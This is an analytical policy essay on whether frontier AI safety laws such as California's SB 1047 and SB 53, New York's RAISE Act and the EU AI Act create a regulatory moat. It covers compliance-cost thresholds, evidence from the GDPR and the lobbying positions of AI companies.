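Nobody has tried any of these systems on frontier models, so both sides argue from the regulation of drugs, aircraft and banks. The best evidence would be a working scheme's records of how long each developer waited, how much the tests cost it, and what the testers found. The critics would be right if newcomers waited longer than incumbents for equally capable models and the tests rarely found anything serious, and the defenders would be right if waiting times were similar and the tests regularly stopped dangerous releases. If newcomers waited longer but the tests were useful, that would be weak capture in Moss and Carpenter's sense, and a reason to fix the scheme rather than scrap it. The government could publish some of these figures now from the voluntary testing under Trump's order.

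A bill could also test companies' motives before any agency exists. It might make only the first company to reach a new level of capability wait for approval, while companies that reach it later could release immediately and have their models tested afterwards. A leading company that wanted a moat would oppose this bill because it would slow only that company. A leader could also object honestly, since a follower's model might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic's framework would hold equally capable models to the same standards, but Amodei has since said he wants a slowdown to spare companies that are catching up, so he would have trouble opposing such a bill outright.

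## Whether compliance costs keep smaller developers out

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that stop short of licensing but require some developers to assess risks, publish documents and report accidents. Whether the cost of compliance creates a moat depends on how high it is and who has to pay it.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose complying with a safety law costs *F* dollars a year, whatever the size of the company. A company with annual revenue *R* then spends a share *F*/*R* of it on compliance. If *F* is $5 million, an invented figure that would pay for 20 people at $250,000 each, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on compliance. A company with $10 million would spend 50 percent, and would probably close or move away.

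If the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the company with $10 million pays nothing, and a company just over the threshold pays 1 percent of its revenue. That is the largest share any company pays, because *F*/*R* falls as revenue grows. With a threshold of *T*, the largest share is *F*/*T*, so at the $500 million threshold, compliance would have to cost $50 million a year to take a tenth of any company's revenue.

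A threshold greatly weakens the charge that regulation is a moat, because it removes the startup's disadvantage and leaves a mid-sized challenger with a small one. Compliance costs the challenger 1 percent of its revenue, compared with 0.01 percent for the leader. A company just under the threshold has a reason to stay there. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $25 million in extra sales to cover the new $5 million compliance bill. But a company that doubles its revenue every year would add those sales in about a month.

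The leaders may also pay less than *F*. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. But a newcomer could put off writing a framework until it had $500 million in revenue.

### Which companies the thresholds catch

| Rule | Computing used in training | Money test | Developers it probably catches in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
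| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $100 million in training computing | At least five: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| SB 53, full duties | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates | The same five |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, full duties | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as SB 53 | The same five |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | None | A dozen or more |
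| Anthropic's 2026 framework | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Perhaps eight |

The last column is an estimate, since developers often keep secret how much computing they use for training. It starts from a list by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. By mid-2025 the group had found 33 models probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, made by twelve companies: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Only two models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Google, Meta and OpenAI have almost certainly passed 10^26 since then, and Amazon, Microsoft and some Chinese companies may have too.

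When a developer published too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimated it from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also listed 22 more models that it believed were under 10^25 FLOP, though it could not rule out that they were over. Outsiders therefore can't always tell whether a rule covers a company, which makes a threshold in FLOP harder to enforce than one in dollars.

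The two state laws impose some requirements on smaller companies that train models above 10^26 FLOP. Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, such a company must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Any company that can afford 10^26 operations can afford this report. The company must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

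New York changed the RAISE Act's financial threshold in a way that helps challengers. The original act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The amended version uses California's revenue threshold instead, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that has raised a lot of money and spent it on chips but has little revenue yet would have had the full duties under the original version, but escapes most of them under the amended one. An incumbent seeking a regulatory moat would presumably want to burden such a company.

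Anthropic's framework is stricter on this challenger than either state law. It sets the computing threshold ten times lower, and it covers a company with no revenue if that company spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A $5 million compliance bill would be 0.5 percent of that budget. But Anthropic also proposes heavier duties than California's, including independent evaluations, a risk report every six months, and a security program meant to withstand spies and disloyal employees. These could easily cost ten times as much, or $50 million, which is 10 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million. A revenue threshold that suits a disclosure law may therefore be too low for Anthropic's framework.

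### How costs can still reach smaller companies

A fixed FLOP limit becomes cheaper to reach as chips improve. Amodei has said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the cost was $30 million, then 10^25 FLOP cost about $8 million. If the price per operation then fell by 30 percent a year (an invented rate), the same computation would cost about $1.4 million after five years, which many startups could afford.

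*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. This matters most in Europe because the EU's threshold has no accompanying financial test. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that people expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Bertuzzi had reported the previous July that France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. France's concern is understandable, since the Paris company Mistral was on Epoch AI's list with a model at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, barely over the threshold, while the leaders were training with several times more.

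The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its abilities or effects are comparable. Under the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated. This makes sense for safety, since a small model with the right tools may be dangerous, but it also means that a small European developer cannot be certain it is exempt just by counting operations.

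Rules can also reach companies that modify other developers' models. New York's original bill counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had spent more than $5 million on computing and had made it by distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's outputs. The $100 million test still exempted most such developers from the main duties, and the amended law dropped the distillation clause. The law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

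The rules are less clear for companies that retrain someone else's open model. Both states count the original training run together with later fine-tuning when deciding whether a model is a frontier model. But they define a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, so a startup that makes modest changes to a very large open model should not count as one. A regulator could clarify this with a sentence of guidance.

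Small developers may face compliance costs from their customers even where the law imposes none on them directly. A bank that has to explain its AI system to a regulator will have questions for the model's developer, and a ten-person company may have nobody to answer them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe how widely such duties can spread under laws that regulate the uses of AI. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. The bill exempted small businesses, but a small developer's larger customers would still have needed its help to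 comply.

Legislators can lower the revenue threshold later. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that California may then need more legislation. Inflation also lowers the threshold in real terms, because SB 53 fixes it at $500 million with no adjustment. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $370 million today. Anthropic's framework adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation. Other states could add costs too, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. A company can reuse most of its documents if these states copy California's definitions, but *F* grows with every new law if each state counts computing differently.

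### What compliance is likely to cost

The most common figures for the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act are €400,000 for some systems and 17 percent on top of development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives both as upper estimates. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats them but describes the 17 percent as a share of a system's total cost. An extra 17 percent on development costs would be about 14.5 percent of the new total. Both papers cite earlier work, and neither measured what any company spent.

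The 17 percent figure comes from a 2021 analysis by Moritz Laurer and colleagues of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. They assumed that a company had none of the required measures in place. Legislators added the Act's duties for general-purpose models later, so the figure is a poor guide to what Mistral or Google pays to meet those duties. A flat cost of €400,000 would ruin a business with a million euros in revenue, but it is only about 1 percent of the cost of a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

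American estimates are even rougher. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, calls such figures "notoriously unreliable". It describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as compliance officers at companies that faced either new Californian privacy rules or a federal reporting rule. Each chatbot estimated the hours of work for the first year and for the years after. Their cost estimates were consistently much higher than the official ones. Officials may underestimate the work, or the chatbots may exaggerate it.

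AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* used four language models to estimate that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year. The annual cost would be 2 to 6 percent of revenue for a company that makes $10 million a year, and at most 0.12 percent for one that makes $500 million. The estimated total for the whole economy ranged from billions to low trillions of dollars, which is too wide to be of much use. AEI admits that the estimates vary widely and that the total includes more companies than the bill would probably regulate. Still, the bill's breadth is a fair worry, since California's water board warned that it might cover Excel workbooks.

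These studies mostly estimate the cost of rules for ordinary businesses that use AI, and fixed costs are most likely to hurt small companies under those rules. A frontier disclosure law covers a handful of companies and requires documents that most of them already produce. Even if complying with SB 53 cost $25 million, five times the hypothetical $5 million, that would be no more than 5 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements.

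### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that compliance costs can drive out small competitors comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their economic model of the app market implied that the GDPR would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

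*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) compares the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. A week afterwards, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely.

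The app study is weak evidence about laws like SB 53. The GDPR applies to a student who collects users' data through a free app, and her *F*/*R* may be infinite, but a frontier law with a $500 million threshold would not apply to her. The study is better evidence about broad rules on the use of AI, or about frontier laws in a future where ordinary companies train models above 10^25 FLOP.

The website study applies better to AI because it shows customers changing suppliers. A website owner who worries about breaking the law may prefer Google to an unknown supplier, even one that has done nothing wrong. A hospital choosing an AI model might reason the same way, and exempting small developers would not reassure it. The exemption might even make matters worse, since the hospital could get a published safety framework from OpenAI and nothing from the startup. A small company can publish one voluntarily,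 but then it pays some of the cost the law exempted it from.

### New competitors since 2023

The market for AI models still appears open to new developers. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* counted 11 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. A quarter of the 81 came from developers in China, and almost half had downloadable weights, though most of the downloadable models were far smaller than the leading closed ones.

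xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek all began in 2023 and rose very quickly. By mid-2025, xAI's Grok-3 had the highest estimated training compute on Epoch AI's list, and Mistral had two models on it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, had copied the approach behind OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before it answers. Meta and Nvidia also had open-weight models above 10^25 FLOP. Inflection, one of the 12 companies on the list, lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, for reasons that had little to do with regulation.

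This record shows that the market was open before the main rules took effect, but it is not evidence that the rules are harmless. The EU's duties for developers of the most advanced models began in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026. Until then it relied on technical discussions with them, which it still prefers as a first step.

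The evidence suggests that computing costs are a much bigger obstacle for smaller developers than compliance costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A company that has raised $1 billion to train models is unlikely to give up because compliance costs $5 million a year.

Ball estimates that the cost of a given AI ability falls about tenfold within roughly a year, as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. A company behind the frontier might therefore spend $10 million to match a model that cost the leader $100 million the year before. A fixed $5 million compliance cost would be 5 percent of the leader's training cost but half of the follower's. So followers need the exemption more as AI gets cheaper, and a rule without one could become a moat even if its text never changed. Better methods also let some followers match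 last year's models with fewer operations, which might keep them under a FLOP threshold. That would help competition, but it would harm safety if last year's models were dangerous.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by applying the rules to large AI companies rather than to models above a certain size. In their sample wording, a law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

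Some argue that the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a poor measure of what it can do. OpenAI released o1 soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its abilities came partly from extra training after the main run and partly from the computing it used while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, even though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's computing threshold. So a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models now, as well as burdening harmless ones later.

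The computing used to train a model is also hard to count. Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the computing behind that text counts. They would also have to decide how to treat failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. If two states set different rules, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Companies would have a reason to arrange their training to fall just under the threshold, and regulators would need costly audits to catch them.

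A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would reward developers for not testing for those abilities. A law that applies to companies based on their spending would not create this incentive. Regulating the company also lets the law cover risks unrelated to a model's size, such as an employee sabotaging the security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products change constantly and whose regulators supervise the whole firm.

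A high spending threshold exempts startups even when computing becomes cheap, which is its main advantage for competition. It would also need to change less often, and generalist legislators would find it easier to update. A company might split itself up to stay under the threshold, but banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control. Attempts to cheat would also be fairly obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

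A spending threshold can miss dangerous models, because a frugal developer could build something capable of helping a terrorist and remain outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier may become dangerous, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating them. They still think the largest developers would need separate rules, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

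SB 53 and Anthropic's framework apply only to developers that exceed both a computing threshold and a financial one. This protects small companies about as well as a spending threshold alone would, but it still requires counting FLOP. A rule based only on spending seems better for competition, provided that regulators can see private companies' unpublished accounts.

### What data would settle the question

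Covered developers know what they spend on compliance, so a regulator could ask each of them for its staff hours, evaluators' fees and delays, and for how much of this work it would do without the law. Only the extra work is a cost of regulation. SB 53 would be a serious moat if a company with $600 million in revenue spent 10 percent of it on that extra work, but it would be hard to call the law a moat if the company spent half a percent.

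Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a "pro rata" share of the cost of the state's new AI office. The clause does not say what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million. Relative to revenue, that is a hundred times more for a company with $500 million in revenue than for one with $50 billion. If they paid in proportion to revenue, each would pay the same percentage. New York could settle the formula in a regulation, and the one the largest developers ask for would be some evidence of whether they want the costs to fall more heavily on smaller competitors.

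California must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update its definitions so that they apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. Researchers could then check whether companies cluster just under a threshold. If many developers report revenue of $480 million, or training runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and very few are just above the threshold, the duties are expensive enough to make companies stay below it.

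Companies that never start are the hardest to observe, so the best available substitute is probably to compare the number of new developers, and the money they raise, before and after each law, in places with and without one. Europe is the most promising place to do this because its threshold does not exempt developers for being small. If new European developers became scarcer after August 2025 than new American ones, and founders or investors blamed the AI Act rather than the price of chips, critics would have good evidence of a moat. Surveys of customers could show whether hospitals and banks are turning down exempt developers because they lack documentation. That would suggest small companies need a cheap standard form rather than a higher threshold.

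## Who fought over California's SB 1047, and what they wanted

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make frontier AI developers guard against catastrophes. Its main duties would have applied to about five companies, most of which had said they wanted governments to regulate AI. Several of them commented on the bill in writing, as did investors, academics and employees. SB 1047 is therefore unusually good evidence of what leading developers want from a safety law.

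### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, if that computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that such models were "not yet known to exist".

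The bill was only about "critical harm", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of similar gravity.

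Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to promptly shut down every copy they controlled. Developers also had to write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, a legally binding safety framework that described their tests and the conditions under which they would shut the model down.

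Before releasing the model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but otherwise it would not need anyone's permission. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer would have 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

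SB 1047 would have let employees take their concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner even if their employer had broken no law. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), a committee expanded this protection after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google asked for something like it. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI, said that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He said SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it.

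If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek damages plus a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how its protocol compared with those of similar developers. That could have raised standards over time, because the company with the weakest protocol would have been the easiest to sue.

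### What changed in August 2024

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a detailed list of requested amendments under the heading "support if amended". On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a longer and more hostile letter that also asked for changes. Y Combinator, which funds young startups, had also circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August.

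| Subject | Before the August amendments | Final bill | Who had asked or complained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; an existing agency and a nine-member board took over some of its powers | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" | Andreessen Horowitz called the old wording vague; Anthropic proposed a test of reasonable care |
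| False statements to the state | Possible prosecution for perjury | Civil penalties only | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| Penalties before any harm | Possible for any violation | Only for an imminent threat, though a court could still order a developer to comply | Anthropic |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered at any cost above 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
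| Shutdown | All covered models | Only models the developer controls | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Deleting a model | A remedy named in the bill | Not named | Anthropic |
| Prices for computing and model access | Public and uniform | No rule | Anthropic |

Wiener told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others. But he refused several of Anthropic's requests. The final bill still required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and kept the broad whistleblower protections and the catch-all clause about other grave harms. Anthropic also wanted the deadline for reporting incidents extended from 72 hours to 15 days, a change it did not get until SB 53.

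Andreessen Horowitz mainly argued that the bill would cover startups. It was partly right about the draft, which set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but much of its other evidence was weak. The firm cited the many AI startups that had raised well over $100 million, but the threshold applied to spending on computing for a single model. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, although that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. It also predicted that cheaper computing would soon bring many more startups under the bill. But the $100 million minimum would have had the opposite effect, since a training run that cost $120 million one year might cost $60 million two years later and fall outside the law.

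The firm's argument about open models was better. Startups often build on free models such as Meta's Llama, so a law that didn't apply to them could still hurt them if it discouraged Meta from releasing the next one. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected that developers would need a way to shut open models down. The August amendments dealt with this, but the bill still required developers to take reasonable care over copies and modified versions of their models, including versions with the safeguards removed. This would be much easier for a company that keeps its weights private.

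### Who took which side

Meta and Google criticized the bill in writing in June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted Meta's complaint that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Google's Alice Friend wrote that it would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). OpenAI (2024) did not oppose the bill until 21 August, after it had been amended. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, complained in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that Big Tech had put profits ahead of the public interest.

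| Who | Would the bill have covered them? | Position in 2024 | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed | The federal government should regulate frontier AI |
| Google | Yes | Critical | The bill would harm innovation and do little about known risks |
| Meta | Yes | Critical | Suitable tests do not exist, and the duties are unrealistic for open models |
| Anthropic, July | Yes | Would support if amended | The state should punish catastrophes, not prescribe precautions |
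| Anthropic (2024), August | Yes | Mildly favourable, without an endorsement | The benefits probably exceed the costs |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Yes | In favour | Governments regulate other products that may endanger the public |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No, though it invests in AI developers | Opposed | The bill would burden startups and favour closed models |
| Y Combinator and more than 130 founders | Few, if any | Opposed | Vague wording could "kill California tech" |
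| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | No | In favour | Advanced AI is dangerous enough to need binding rules |
| Fei-Fei Li of Stanford | No | Opposed | The bill would hurt open models and academic research |
| More than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers | Their employers, mostly | In favour | Severe risks may come soon, and testing for them is feasible |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | No | Sponsors | Companies should have to keep the safety promises they make |

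The academics had financial interests too. Li had recently founded a startup, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who predicted that Chinese open models would overtake American ones if the bill passed, had co-founded the AI company Databricks. The employees' letter is harder to explain by self-interest, since many signatories probably owned shares in companies the bill would have burdened.

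OpenAI argued in its letter that federal agencies should handle weapons risks and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, but it did not object to the audits, the shutdown capability or the 72-hour deadline. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. That was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to state agencies. But the three federal bills it said it supported would, by its own description, have backed a government safety institute, access to research resources and AI education, none of which would restrict a developer.

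OpenAI also cited its voluntary commitments to the White House as part of the federal effort already under way. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) made the same argument for its members. Critics who accuse companies of safety-washing would expect this use of voluntary promises to argue against a law. However, SB 1047 went beyond those promises by adding audits and liability, so a company could oppose the bill and still intend to keep its promises.

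Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice thought liability was the real reason for the backlash. He told The Markup that liability is "alien to tech". OpenAI's letter never mentions liability, so it neither supports nor contradicts him.

### What Anthropic actually asked for

Anthropic said it did not support the July 2024 draft of SB 1047. It promised to support the bill if Wiener made all the changes it requested, and said it "may or may not" do so if he made only some. Later accounts often say that Anthropic opposed the bill. Lansing, for example, wrote in 2026 that the company had "publicly opposed" it, citing a July 2024 article. That was true of the July draft, but not of a bill with all the requested changes.

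Anthropic's main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state decides what precautions a developer must take and can sue before any harm occurs. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and using it for one product launch had exposed many ambiguities. The company wanted the state to require developers to publish a safety protocol and punish them for lying about it, but not dictate its contents. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, even one caused by a terrorist.

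Anthropic explained this by comparing AI developers to laptop makers. Courts would not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the maker had no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer can train a model to refuse such requests, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to try.

This proposal would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits, which a company looking only for good publicity would presumably avoid. The proposal's weakness is that liability deters least when the harm is largest. A company worth $20 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for only 4 percent of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Anthropic suggested that sceptics could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril", but other people would bear most of the harm.

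On 21 August, the day OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. He said the bill had ended up "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. He still worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred, and that badly run audits might not focus on safety. He thought companies like his could probably manage the burden. He did not ask Newsom to sign or veto the bill.

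Anthropic opposed one draft of SB 1047, helped to rewrite it, and then judged the revised bill probably worth having. The company made this history less clear when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier effort. In August 2024, it had praised SB 1047 for leaving the details of the safety protocol to each company.

Amodei's letter is only modest evidence of sincerity. Anthropic already had a safety policy like the one the bill required, so much of the law would have required little change from the company. The liability was a real burden, but a full endorsement would have been clearer evidence than a list of pros and cons.

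### Newsom's veto

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".

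Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous. The bill would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold every year, but not the $100 million minimum cost (except for inflation), so the agency could not have added a cheap model that turned out to be good at designing pathogens. But the obvious remedy is to cover such models too. A law that covers only some dangerous models is still better than one that covers none, unless it makes people careless about the rest, and he gave no evidence that it would.

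If California had followed Newsom's reasoning and regulated every model that might be dangerous, including small ones, many small developers would have had to test their models just to find out whether the law applied. That would have created the problem startups were complaining about, and a stronger regulatory moat than anything in SB 1047.

Newsom's other objection was that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection makes more sense for a model that screens job applicants, where the danger depends on the use, than for the harms in SB 1047. A general chatbot that can explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework helper. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argued that restrictions on use are no substitute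 for building a system safely, because nobody can enforce them on the users or on the system itself. The bill's duties also applied to the model and concerned critical harm, so developers did not have to assess every basic function separately.

The message makes more sense as a call for better evidence. Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, and he appointed several academics to study the question. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that one was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties also fall only on the largest developers, so his objection to singling them out was probably not decisive. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability and compulsory audits, which suggests that he minded the earlier bill's strictness more than its scope.

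### Does the opposition refute the moat charge?

Of the five developers that SB 1047 would most likely have covered, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic eventually gave it half-hearted approval, and only xAI's founder clearly supported it. In August 2024 xAI was a year-old company trying to catch up, so it had no lead to protect. These positions don't fit the simplest prediction of the moat theory, which is that companies will support the safety rules that cover them.

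This refutes the claim that the leading companies wanted SB 1047 to shut out competitors, and any general rule that incumbents welcome safety regulation. A leading firm profits from raising its rivals' costs only if market prices rise enough. SB 1047 exempted nearly everyone except the leaders, so smaller competitors could have kept prices down while the leaders paid for auditors and lawyers.

But a company can oppose a rule that would still entrench it. Suppose a rule costs an incumbent $40 million a year and a well-funded challenger $30 million. The challenger cuts back as a result, which brings the incumbent $15 million in extra profit. The incumbent still loses $25 million overall, so it opposes the rule even though the rule would weaken its rival. The companies' letters can't show whether SB 1047 would have had this effect, which depends on its costs for companies such as xAI and on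 whether it would have discouraged open models.

A company may also prefer a weak law to both a strict law and no law. Anthropic's letters fit this pattern, since it liked its own version best and preferred the amended bill to nothing. A company might rank the options this way for cynical reasons, because a weak law would prevent a stricter one or make its products look safe, or because it sincerely thought the strict law was badly designed.

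Anthropic asked for a higher threshold for fine-tuned models, and for a state agency that could only narrow the law's coverage. Both amendments would have spared its smaller competitors, so neither looks like an attempt to build a regulatory moat. Its request to delete the clause on uniform prices fits that accusation best. The clause would have made cloud companies and model developers publish their prices, and barred anticompetitive terms. It might have helped a new developer buy computing on the same terms as Anthropic, whose investors include Amazon and Google. Anthropic justified the request by pointing out that the clause had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

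The moat theory also predicts that startups' investors would tolerate a law that binds only the largest developers, but Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fought SB 1047 hard. Perhaps they did not trust the exemption for smaller developers to last, worried about the law's effect on open models, or hoped that some of their companies would grow large enough for the law to cover them. They may also have opposed regulating AI development at all. Andreessen Horowitz argued in its letter that regulation should focus on bad outcomes and leave innovation alone, an objection that no threshold would satisfy.

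Critics of the industry might instead see the bill's defeat as corrosive capture. The case for industry influence is strong. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the letters are good evidence of intent and effort, and Wiener's own statement shows that industry requests shaped the amendments. The case for capture is incomplete, however. It is harder to show that lobbying caused the veto, because Newsom also heard from Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who may well have disliked a state law on national security without any persuasion from the industry. People also disagree about whether the bill served the public interest.

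### What the concessions bought

Some of the concessions made the bill worse at preventing disasters. The Frontier Model Division would have accredited auditors, reviewed developers' certifications every year and advised the attorney general about possible violations. Without it, lawyers with little knowledge of AI would have had to notice a bad protocol themselves. The June draft also required a certificate from an accredited auditor before each release, starting in 2028. The final bill required an annual audit instead, but developers did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

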